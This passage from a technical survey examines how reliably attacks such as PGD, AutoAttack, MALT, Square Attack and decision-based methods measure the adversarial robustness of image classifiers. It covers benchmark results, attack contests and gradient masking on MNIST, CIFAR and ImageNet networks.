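| Engstrom and colleagues | multi-step PGD | 53.29% | 51.90% | 49.25% |
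| Rice and colleagues | multi-step PGD | 58% | 56.82% | 53.42% |
| Wong and colleagues | random-start FGSM | 46.06% | 45.93% | 43.21% |
| Shafahi | recycled gradients | 46.19% | 44.45% | 41.47% |
| Zhang and Wang | one step on features | 60.6% | 57.31% | 36.64% |
| Wang and Zhang | one targeted step, altered labels | 66.9% | 61.03% | 26.93% |

The networks trained on multi-step PGD lost between 3.0 and 4.6 points from their published figures. Part of that loss came from running PGD for longer, which accounts for 2.2 of the 3.0 points lost by the network of Mądry and colleagues. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the network of Rice and colleagues fell from 28.1% to 18.95%. Most of that drop came from plain PGD, which alone lowered the figure to 20.57%.

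Most of the remaining drop in accuracy on Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network came from targeting specific wrong classes. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and five restarts left 56.76% accuracy, almost the same as plain PGD. The untargeted DLR loss lowered accuracy to 55.72%, and the targeted version lowered it to 53.43%. This is consistent with the 2.3-point gap that Robey and colleagues found between PGD and BETA, which also searches each wrong class separately.

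The networks also differ in AutoAttack accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attack used to train them. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that slightly different training settings can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. The difference between 44.04% and 53.42% in the table therefore does not measure how well each network's training attack worked.

### Why some networks collapsed

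Training with an attack that takes little compute does not by itself explain the two large failures, because Wong's and Shafahi's networks were trained that way and lost only 2.9 and 4.7 points. On MNIST, though, Wong and colleagues' network lost 5.8 points, while Mądry and colleagues' network lost only 1.1.

Wang and Zhang's experiments suggest that their high figure came from changes to the labels, ε and the length of training. A network trained on their one-step attack with ordinary labels had 43.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Altering the labels raised this to about 55%, training with ε = 4 while testing at ε = 8 raised it to 63.1%, and training for longer raised it to 66.9%. But the final network was much less robust under AutoAttack than the one trained on seven-step PGD. Croce and Hein did not test the intermediate versions,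 so it is unknown how much each change contributed to the failure.

Wang and Zhang aimed for small gradients with respect to the input, reasoning that gradient attacks would then probably fail regardless of the number of steps. But small gradients can also indicate gradient masking.

Some signs of gradient masking were visible at the time. As the number of PGD steps rose from 20 to 100, the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network fell from 66.9% to 63.7%, while that of their copy of the 2017 network fell only 0.4 points. The Carlini–Wagner loss also gave a stronger attack than cross-entropy on their networks, but not on the copy. However, attacks transferred from other networks were weaker than direct ones, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy was still 59.3% after 1,000 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, more than twice the accuracy under AutoAttack.

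Zhang and Wang's network had 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.6%, the published figure, under 100 steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss. In one control experiment, they replaced the training attack with random noise and kept everything else the same, including heavily softened training labels. The resulting network had 18.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, whereas an ordinarily trained network had none. Random noise is a very weak attack, so some of that apparent robustness probably came from gradients that PGD could not use. The network trained with the full method had 64.42% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 37.29% with targeted DLR.

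Adversarial training does not guarantee that accuracy measured with PGD is reliable if other parts of the training change. Pang and colleagues published an adversarially trained network that used a different training loss, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 55.0% to 43.48%. They had earlier published two networks, one with adversarial training and one without, with reported accuracies of 34.0% and 30.4% at ε = 0.02. AutoAttack reduced one to 1.02% and the other to zero.

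### The three claims after the re-test

All four attacks in AutoAttack, including Square Attack, count as first-order, so the re-test is direct evidence on the first-order claim. For the three CIFAR-10 networks trained on multi-step PGD, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.8, 2.7 and 3.4 points beyond a long run of plain PGD. Depending on the network, between 1.8% and 6.0% of the images that withstood PGD were misclassified under another first-order attack. On an ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues, the gap was 3.8 points. PGD on cross-entropy is therefore nearly, but not quite, the strongest first-order attack on these networks. The first-order claim holds if "much better" means more than about 4 points.

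The collapsed networks' training departed from the 2017 recipe, so they are not evidence against that claim. They do show that it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat any network that does well against PGD as robust. Wang and Zhang's network classified at least 3,100 of the 10,000 test images correctly under plain PGD but misclassified them under other gradient attacks.

Even for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, an image can have a harmful perturbation that PGD misses. AutoAttack found such perturbations for at least 79 test images on which 100 steps of PGD with five restarts had found none.

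There is less evidence that PGD training makes a network robust to every attack in the threat set. AutoAttack did not do much better than PGD on the PGD-trained networks, but it includes no attack that analyses the network piece by piece.

### Why the result is still an upper bound

The robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is an upper bound, just as it is with any single attack, because all four of its attacks can miss the same harmful perturbation. Three of the four follow gradients, so they can fail for the same reason. In the toy problem, FAB would start from d = 0, where the slope gives it no direction, and most Auto-PGD runs would also miss the harmful region.

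Some of AutoAttack's accuracy figures are clearly too high. One network with a discontinuous activation function had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 8.0% under a longer run of Square Attack on 500 images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists another network with 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 68.94% under a different gradient attack. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

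One of the MNIST networks in the study also had a lower bound on its robust accuracy, because its designers had trained it to make proofs of robustness possible. They had certified 93.32% of test images as robust, and the network classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Under the strongest plain PGD attack, the network had scored 95.21%, which is at least 1.25 points too high. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack shows only that true robust accuracy is at most 44.04%.

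## Open attack contests, leaderboards and attacks since AutoAttack

An upper bound on robust accuracy is more informative if many people have tried to lower it. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used their PGD recipe to train two networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and invited anyone to attack them. Other researchers later held a much larger competition. A public leaderboard now lists each network's lowest accuracy under any attack reported to the leaderboard.

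### The MNIST challenge

The MNIST contest allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and each entry was a perturbed copy of all 10,000 test images. Mądry and his co-authors at first kept the network's weights secret, so entrants had to transfer perturbations from other networks. Running PGD on one public PGD-trained network produced perturbations that left the secret network with 97.79% accuracy, and running it against three separately trained copies left 93.54%. The best transfer entry, AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate perturbations, left 92.76%. That is nearly as low as the 92.52% left by a single 100-step run of PGD on the secret network itself.

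Mądry and his co-authors released the weights in October 2017 and accepted white-box entries from November 2017 until May 2022. The table shows two of their own PGD entries, both using the cross-entropy loss, and every later entry that lowered the record.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy | Further images broken (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 100-step PGD, one run | 92.52% | – |
| November 2017 | 100-step PGD, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 290 |
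| May 2018 | gradient steps towards the best-chosen wrong class | 88.85% | 77 |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 6 |
| January 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.59% | 20 |
| January 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% | 3 |
| February 2019 | Interval Attacks, new entry | 88.42% | 14 |
| February 2019 | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% | 36 |
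| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% | 2 |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | 4 |

Restarts account for 290 of the 452 further images, far more than any later idea. The next largest gain came from aiming at a particular wrong class, as BETA does. Distributionally Adversarial Attack is related to PGD but computes the perturbations for many images jointly. Interval Attacks bound the network's outputs over whole regions of the box, then use gradients to search a promising region, so they use more information than a first-order attack does.

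After February 2019, two and a half years of entries lowered the record by only six images. Four other attacks came close without setting a record:

- MultiTargeted, which picks a new wrong class at each restart (88.36%);
- an attack that keeps several levels of gradient size where PGD keeps only the sign (88.32%);
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients (88.25%);
- PGD with a new kind of starting point, output diversified initialization (88.13%).

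The best entry beat PGD with 50 restarts by 1.62 points. This small gap is good evidence for the first-order claim on this network if "PGD" means PGD with many restarts, but a single 100-step PGD run overstated the network's robustness by at least 4.5 points.

Accuracy against all the entries combined may be even lower than 88.00%. The leaderboard scores each entry separately, so an image that only a lower-ranked entry broke still counts as correctly classified in the top entry's figure. AutoAttack avoids this by counting an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds.

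### The CIFAR-10 challenge

Mądry and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 contest in the same way, with perturbations limited to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and released the weights in December 2017. Their 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 47.04%. In August 2018 the entrant Tianhang Zheng lowered this to 45.21% using PGD with ten restarts, and to 44.71% using Distributionally Adversarial Attack.

Croce and Hein list 47.04% as the published accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so AutoAttack's 44.04% is probably for the same network. If so, restarting PGD reduced the number of correctly classified images by 183, Distributionally Adversarial Attack reduced it by 50 more, and AutoAttack by another 67. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than 20-step PGD with ten restarts. As on MNIST, rerunning PGD from new random points lowered accuracy more than switching to a different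 attack did.

### Better starting points

Random points in the box differ pixel by pixel, but the network's output is nearly the same for all of them. In the earlier linear classifier, with 784 weights of size 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 1.57, but a random point typically changes it by only about 0.03 because most of the small changes cancel. A hundred random starts therefore all begin at almost the same output.

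Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) proposed output diversified initialization (ODI), which chooses starting points for PGD that are spread out in the network's outputs. ODI draws a random direction in the space of class scores and takes a few gradient steps that move the scores that way, and PGD starts from the resulting point. Each restart draws a new direction, so one run might begin where "cat" scores unusually high and another where "truck" does. Tashiro and colleagues reported that ODI lowered the measured accuracy of recent defences by 1% to 17%. On CIFAR-10, PGD with ODI outperformed the best existing attacks on robust networks in about a fiftieth of the computing time.

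ODI had its largest test in a 2021 competition that Tsinghua University and Alibaba organized. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams took part. They attacked 15 adversarially trained networks in the first stage and another 15, unknown to them, in the later stages. Each set had 13 networks that classified CIFAR-10 images and two that classified ImageNet images. An attack could compute at most 100 gradients per image on average, and its score was the average share of images that the networks misclassified.

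The team that finished fourth reported its first-stage score after each main change to its attack:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18% |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76% |
| the same, with a new target class at each restart | 52.09% |
| the same, with momentum | 52.23% |
| the same, with starts aimed at another real image's scores instead of ODI | 52.40% |

Switching from plain PGD to PGD with ODI accounted for 5.6 of the 6.2 points. Some of that gain may have come from more restarts rather than from the starting points, since the team did not say how often plain PGD restarted. The 15 networks also included Zhang and Wang's, on which AutoAttack had lowered accuracy 21 points further than plain PGD had. A similar drop on that network would add 1.4 points to the average gain, so the gain on ordinary PGD-trained networks was probably smaller.

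The top six teams finished between 50.887% and 51.104%, a range of about 22 images in 10,000. The winners ran 17 restarts of increasing length, shrank the step size within each one and gave up early on images whose loss stayed low. The runners-up rescaled the scores before computing cross-entropy, which, like AutoAttack's DLR loss, prevents vanishing gradients. They also ran a short trial on each network. If accuracy fell sharply when the attack aimed at particular wrong classes, they treated the network as not really robust and spent the remaining steps on nine target classes.

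S3L, the third-place team, found that across the adversarially trained networks, PGD easily broke about 50% of images and about 40% were almost impossible to break. That left about 10% for the teams to compete over. S3L saved gradient steps by first attacking each image with a larger threat set, for example one twice as wide. If that attack failed, the team assumed the image was robust at the real limit and dropped it. By S3L's own count, this wrongly excluded only about one image in 10,000, but that count can include only images that some other attack broke.

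### Standings on RobustBench in April 2026

RobustBench lists two figures for each network: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. In its April 2026 CIFAR-10 table, with the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, the top network scores 73.71% on both. It comes from a 2024 study and was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th of 99, at 44.04%.

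A later or adapted attack lowered the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 99 networks. Eleven of these have no special component, and their researchers had tested them with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted together. For these 11, the figure fell by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

The other 83 pairs of identical figures are weaker evidence, because they may only mean that nobody reported a stronger attack to RobustBench. For example, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table lists one network at 36.88% in both columns, although MALT, an attack published in 2024, had reduced its accuracy to 36.81%.

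The larger reductions are for networks with components that interfere with gradients. Researchers add MeanSparse, for instance, to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. A neural-ODE block, another such component, computes part of the network's output by solving a differential equation. For four of these networks, the tables also list the adversarially trained network that researchers added the component to.

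| Added component | Original network, lowest known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| neural-ODE block, on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

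Every component seems to add 1.0 to 4.7 points of robustness under AutoAttack, but all four networks score lower than the originals under adapted attacks. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran Auto-PGD and replaced the operator with a smoother one when computing gradients. For the neural-ODE network, they added perturbations computed on the original network. The success of these transferred perturbations is a sign of gradient masking.

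AutoAttack's figures have therefore held up well for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but not for networks with an added component that hampers the attack. In all four cases the original network was adversarially trained, so we can't judge from a network's training method alone whether to trust its AutoAttack figure.

### MALT and the choice of target class

AutoAttack's targeted runs aim only at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, out of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir observed in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that a high-scoring class isn't always easy to reach.

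Suppose the correct class scores 10, class A scores 8 and class B scores 5. Class A looks like the better target. But suppose the gap to A closes by 1 for each unit of distance the attacker moves, while the gap to B closes by 10. The attacker must then move 2 units to reach A and only half a unit to reach B. For a linear classifier this calculation is exact, and the nearest wrong class is the class j with the smallest value of

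(score of the correct class − score of class j) / ‖gradient of that difference‖

MALT computes this ratio for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and runs Auto-PGD against the nine with the smallest values. The proof for linear classifiers uses Euclidean distance. With a limit on each pixel, the exact ratio would divide by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as FAB does. For the per-pixel threat sets in the experiments, MALT would therefore be only a rule of thumb even if the network were linear.

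The attack needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In practice it ran about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues tested it on nine of the most robust networks for these datasets. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and up to seven more out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and one to three more out of 5,000 on ImageNet. For two of the additional ImageNet images, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack had never tried them. Ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 broke no further images on the network they tried.

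On these nine networks, a single gradient method, Auto-PGD with well-chosen targets, matched the whole ensemble, and FAB and Square Attack added nothing.

Melamed and her co-authors suggest that this works because the networks are almost linear over the distances between images and their adversarial examples. They compared each network's scores along the way to an adversarial example with a straight-line prediction from the unperturbed image, and the two were usually close. The scores looked less linear for one image that AutoAttack had failed to break. They conjecture that networks are less linear in the adversarial directions of images that are hard to attack. If so, gradients are least informative for the images that existing attacks fail to break.

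### Ensembles built by a program

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand, whereas Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method, AutoAE, starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step.

For example, suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in ten steps and 48 in 50 steps, while attack B breaks 45 in 30 steps, including ten images that the ten-step run of A misses. AutoAE first picks the ten-step run of A, which breaks four images per step. It then picks B, which adds ten images in 30 steps, because a 50-step run of A would add only eight.

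As the ensemble grows, each added attack can break fewer new images. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that, on the network and images used to build it, their ensemble breaks at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many images as the best ensemble that could be built from the same pool of attacks with the same number of steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many breakable images every attack in the pool misses.

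Liu and his co-authors built two ensembles from the attacks in AutoAttack, one for per-pixel limits and one for Euclidean limits, using a single CIFAR-10 network for each. They then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack and another automatically built combination in all but one case, and in 29 cases they set a new lowest robust accuracy. So for many leading networks, the kinds of attack AutoAttack uses could push accuracy slightly below the figure AutoAttack gave.

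### The 2026 attack-frontier study

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of attacks. It builds on AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that ranks attacks by how close they come to the best result of a pool. Every attack in the pool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision on an image. The smallest perturbation that any of them finds is the frontier for that image. If three attacks find perturbations of size 9/255, 7/255 and 8/255, the frontier is 7/255. The frontiers for all images together give the lowest accuracy to which the pool can reduce the network at every ε.

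Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues used a greedy program much like AutoAE to build ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. They chose the attacks on 17 networks and tested the ensembles on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on these 13 networks.

| Limit on the perturbation | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the standard ε | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack at the standard ε |
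|---|---|---|---|
| sum of absolute changes | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Euclidean length | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| each pixel | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The whole-curve comparison is approximate because AutoAttack tests one ε at a time. Scionis et al. ran it at ten values of ε and drew straight lines between the results.

Twelve of the 13 networks were adversarially trained against per-pixel changes, and one against changes to a limited number of pixels. The gains under the other two limits therefore come from perturbations the networks had not been trained to resist. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy under a Euclidean limit fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Four of the 17 networks in the first group were trained against Euclidean changes, and on those four the new ensemble and AutoAttack gave results within 0.1 points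 of each other.

For the threat set used in training, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger than the new ensemble on two PGD-trained networks by Engstrom and colleagues. AutoAttack left 51.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.2% on ImageNet, while the ensemble left 51.5% and 33.1%. A larger budget would probably help the ensemble little. Under the per-pixel limit, it came 99.29% of the way to the frontier on average with 4,000 passes, and tripling the budget brought it to 99.57%. Scionis and colleagues suggest this is because most research has concentrated on the per-pixel limit.

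### Close to the true value, or alike in what they miss

Measured accuracy could have levelled off because nearly all the remaining images are robust, or because the attacks all fail on the same breakable images. The leaderboards would look the same in either case.

Two attacks can break nearly the same images and still both miss others. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method can be applied to two gradient-based attacks that each break 5,000 images, 4,950 of which are the same. If the attacks succeeded independently, each would be finding about 99% of all breakable images, so there would be about 5,050 such images and the two attacks together would already have found them. But if 300 other images had harmful perturbations that no gradient leads to, both attacks would miss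 all 300 and the overlap would still be 99%.

Most attacks since 2020 overlap heavily with each other or with earlier attacks. Five of the top six teams in the 2021 competition used ODI or a close variant of it. MALT runs Auto-PGD, AutoAE draws on the attacks in AutoAttack, and the pool used for the 2026 frontier contains only gradient attacks. Scionis and his co-authors warn that their ensembles do not reliably test defences that obscure gradients.

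The MNIST challenge is better evidence, because its entrants tried a wider range of methods. Square Attack uses no gradients and Interval Attacks use bounds over whole regions, yet both finished within half a point of the record. So there are probably not many images on which gradient attacks fail to fool that network but other attacks succeed. However, Interval Attacks use gradients for the final search, and Square Attack could miss some of the same small regions as PGD.

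The similarity of the attacks matters little for the first-order claim, which only compares PGD with other first-order attacks. On ordinary PGD-trained networks, years of competition have produced attacks that beat PGD with many restarts by a few points at most. Testing the any-attack and no-perturbation claims requires other methods, but the 2021 competition allowed only gradient-based ones. S3L noted that verification software could have shown which images were really robust.

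## Attacks that use no gradients

Almost every attack in the contests and leaderboards followed the gradient, so those attacks could all miss the same harmful perturbations. An attack that never computes a gradient is a separate test. If it beats PGD with similar effort, even though PGD has full access to the network, the gradient was misleading or vanishing.

Gradient-free attacks use less information than a first-order attack may use, so if one clearly beats PGD, that also counts against the first-order claim. Mądry and colleagues predicted that their networks would be even more robust to attackers without gradients than to PGD.

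### Square Attack and SPSA

Score-based attacks query the network and read the score of each class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. For a box-shaped threat set, the attack works as follows:

1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
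2. Pick a random square and a random sign for each colour channel. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε, according to the sign.
3. Query the network. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class and the best wrong class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

With AutoAttack's budget of 5,000 queries per image, the first squares on a CIFAR-10 photograph are 29 pixels wide and the last ones four.

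The squares work well against convolutional networks because each filter processes a small patch of neighbouring pixels. A uniform square fills many such patches, while scattered changes tend to cancel out. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with uniform squares and 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs.

In the toy problem, where PGD failed from nine in ten starting points, Square Attack almost always succeeds within a few queries. It starts at d = −1 or d = 1, and from −1 it soon tries a jump to 1, where the score is higher, so the flat stretch in between doesn't stop it. But the attack tries only the corners of the box, except where a pixel would leave the valid range. If the only harmful values were around d = 0.5, it would never find them, while PGD could reach them from a nearby starting point.

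SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues used to test defences, estimates the gradient from scores. It adds a small random pattern v of +1s and −1s to the image, scaled by a number c, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two losses:

estimated gradient = v · [L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v)] / (2c)

The attack averages this over many patterns, takes a step in the resulting direction and projects back into the threat set, as PGD does. A large c lets SPSA measure the score beyond a flat stretch. At d = 0.4 in the toy problem, SPSA with c = 0.5 compares a score of 0.40 on the right with 0.05 on the left and correctly steps right. With c = 0.01 both scores are zero, so SPSA, like PGD, has no direction to step in.

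The estimate gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the loss is linear, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)) for n patterns and d inputs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 inputs, 100 patterns require 200 queries and give a cosine of about 0.18. Raising the cosine to 0.71 takes about 6,000 queries per step.

### Attacks that see only the decision

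Decision-based attacks learn only which class the network chose. Far from the decision boundary, small changes to the image then give no information at all, so these attacks start from an image that the network already gets wrong. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) starts from random noise, for example, and then repeats three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image about the same.
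2. Take a small step towards the original image.
3. Keep the new point if the network still misclassifies it, and otherwise go back.

The attack succeeds if this walk ends inside the threat set. If we extend the toy function beyond the threat set and start at d = 3, the walk stops near d = 0.95, which is inside. If we start at d = −3, it stops near d = −1.2, where the score falls below 0.6. The attack fails because this point is outside the set.

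HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), needs fewer queries because it estimates which direction to move in. It tries many small random changes to an image on the decision boundary, then averages them after flipping the sign of those that don't cause a mistake. The average points roughly towards the misclassified side. The attack steps in that direction, then finds the boundary again by binary search along the line back to the original image.

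RayS, by Chen and Gu (2020), considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction of large blocks of pixels first, then smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

### Perturbations from another network

A transfer attack uses another network's gradients instead of the target's, so gradient masking in the target does not affect the search. It also needs no queries to the target.

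The strength of a transfer attack depends heavily on the network used to generate the perturbations. Mądry and colleagues tested their wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD perturbations. Perturbations from a normally trained network of the same design lowered its accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Those from a smaller PGD-trained network lowered it to 72.1%, and those from a separately trained copy of the wide network lowered it to 64.2%. Attacking the network directly lowered it much further, to 50.0%. Resistance to perturbations from a normally trained network is therefore almost no evidence of robustness.

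### Photographs and handwritten digits

Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on all 49 deterministic networks in their study. The table shows six that were trained on multi-step PGD, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR networks, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 53.10% |
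| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 51.72% | 58.12% |
| CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 57.00% | 61.37% |
| CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues | 53.83% | 20.57% | 23.57% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 63.4% | 31.0% | 46.8% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% |

On photographs, Auto-PGD, which uses gradients, was stronger than Square Attack every time, as expected if the gradient is informative. On the MNIST network, Square Attack was stronger by two percentage points, so it fooled the network on at least 201 images where Auto-PGD had failed.

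Square Attack's MNIST result does not come from using more computation than PGD. The network's published accuracy, 89.62%, was measured with 50 restarts of 100-step PGD, or 5,000 gradient steps per image. Square Attack used 5,000 queries per image, and a query takes less computation than a gradient step.

Square Attack lowered the accuracy of all nine MNIST networks in the study below the published figures. On eight of them, it beat the best of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks by 0.6 to 5.6 points. On the ninth, Square Attack and targeted Auto-PGD both reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

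Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to a million queries per image (50 restarts of 20,000) to lower the accuracy of the 2017 MNIST network to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack at the time. Their attack also lowered the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with TRADES to 92.58%, a new record and 0.75 points below the best white-box result.

Decision-based attacks did much worse in the box. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained their own MNIST networks and attacked 1,000 test images. The network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy under PGD and 98.5% under Boundary Attack++, an early version of HopSkipJump. Another network, trained only against changes of limited Euclidean length, kept just 0.4% accuracy under PGD in the box but 78.5% under Boundary Attack++, so a test using only the decision-based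 attack would have made it look robust.

### Thresholds in the first layer

The MNIST reversal probably comes from something visible in the network's weights. In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues looked at the first layer of their PGD-trained MNIST networks and found that only three of the 32 filters did anything. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time and ignored values below a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh describe the filters of the network whose weights had been secret in the contest. Each has roughly the form

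relu(a·(x − t))

where x is the pixel's value and t the threshold. Two filters have a threshold of 0.3, with a equal to 0.6 in one and 1.34 in the other. The third has a threshold of 0.7, with a equal to 0.86. Nobody designed these filters. They emerged from training.

Most MNIST pixels are black (0) or white (1). With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither crosses a threshold. No permitted change to a black pixel has any effect, so its gradient is zero and the robustness is real. Tramèr and Boneh therefore concluded that PGD works well inside the box, where the loss is flat but smooth.

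But the edges of the digits contain grey pixels, and these can cross a threshold. For example, the attacker may raise a pixel from 0.15 to 0.45. PGD's random start leaves this pixel below 0.3 three times in four. All three filters are then off and the gradient is zero, so PGD does not raise the pixel further. Square Attack sets the pixel straight to 0.45 and checks whether the scores change. This would explain both Square Attack's advantage and the large benefit of restarts on MNIST, since every restart puts a different set of grey pixels above the threshold. Neither paper tested this explanation.

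Thresholds alone do not stop PGD. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

The thresholds have a much larger effect when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A length of 2.5 is enough to turn six black pixels white, which takes them past both thresholds. But at a black pixel the gradient is zero, so PGD has no information about which six to choose. The 2017 paper reported, on the strength of PGD, that the MNIST network had "quite good accuracy" even at a length of 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues later found otherwise:

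| Maximum length | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a perturbation length of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts overstated the network's robustness by at least 33 points. Other score-based attacks with the same budget of 10,000 queries varied widely in effectiveness. Bandits, which estimates gradients, reduced accuracy to 32.4%, while SignHunter left it at 94.9% because it tried only the corners of a small box inside the permitted ball.

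Mądry and colleagues had trained the network only against per-pixel changes, so its weakness to these longer changes is not a failure of the training. The measurement failed because PGD relies on gradients, and a pixel's gradient can be zero whether the pixel is harmless or only seems so.

### Masking inside the training threat set

Tramèr and Boneh found masking for the same perturbations used in training, which threatens the first-order claim more seriously. They trained MNIST networks against three threat sets at once: changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, changes of Euclidean length at most 2, and changes whose absolute values add up to at most 10. They trained one network on the strongest of the three perturbations for each image, and another on all three. The table gives accuracy under the Euclidean limit. The combined figure counts an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly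 under every Euclidean attack they ran.

| Threat set in training | PGD | Boundary Attack | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| per pixel only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Euclidean only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| all three, strongest | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| all three, together | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |

Two networks were trained against all three kinds of perturbation, and their training included Euclidean perturbations throughout, each computed with 100 steps of PGD. Yet the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted class, beat PGD by 16 points on one network and 13 on the other. Both networks had learned threshold filters, which protect against per-pixel changes and hide the gradient for the other two kinds of perturbation.

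The weakest of the four networks under the Euclidean limit appears the most robust when tested only with PGD, although it was never trained for that limit. Its loss under Euclidean PGD was also lower than that of the network trained to minimize that loss. A masked network can therefore be a better solution to the training problem than a robust one. The network trained only on Euclidean changes happened to reach a solution with a higher loss and much more real robustness. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training on a strong first-order attack can lead to gradient masking, which earlier researchers had thought such training avoided.

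*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) repeated both combined training methods on MNIST and also often found masked gradients. The networks resisted gradient attacks reasonably well, but the one trained on all perturbations together was weak against decision-based attacks that limit the sum of the changes.

The first-order claim is false for these networks on any reasonable reading of "much better". They fully qualify as PGD-trained, although their threat set combines three shapes and that of the 2017 networks had only one.

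### Whether the effect goes beyond MNIST

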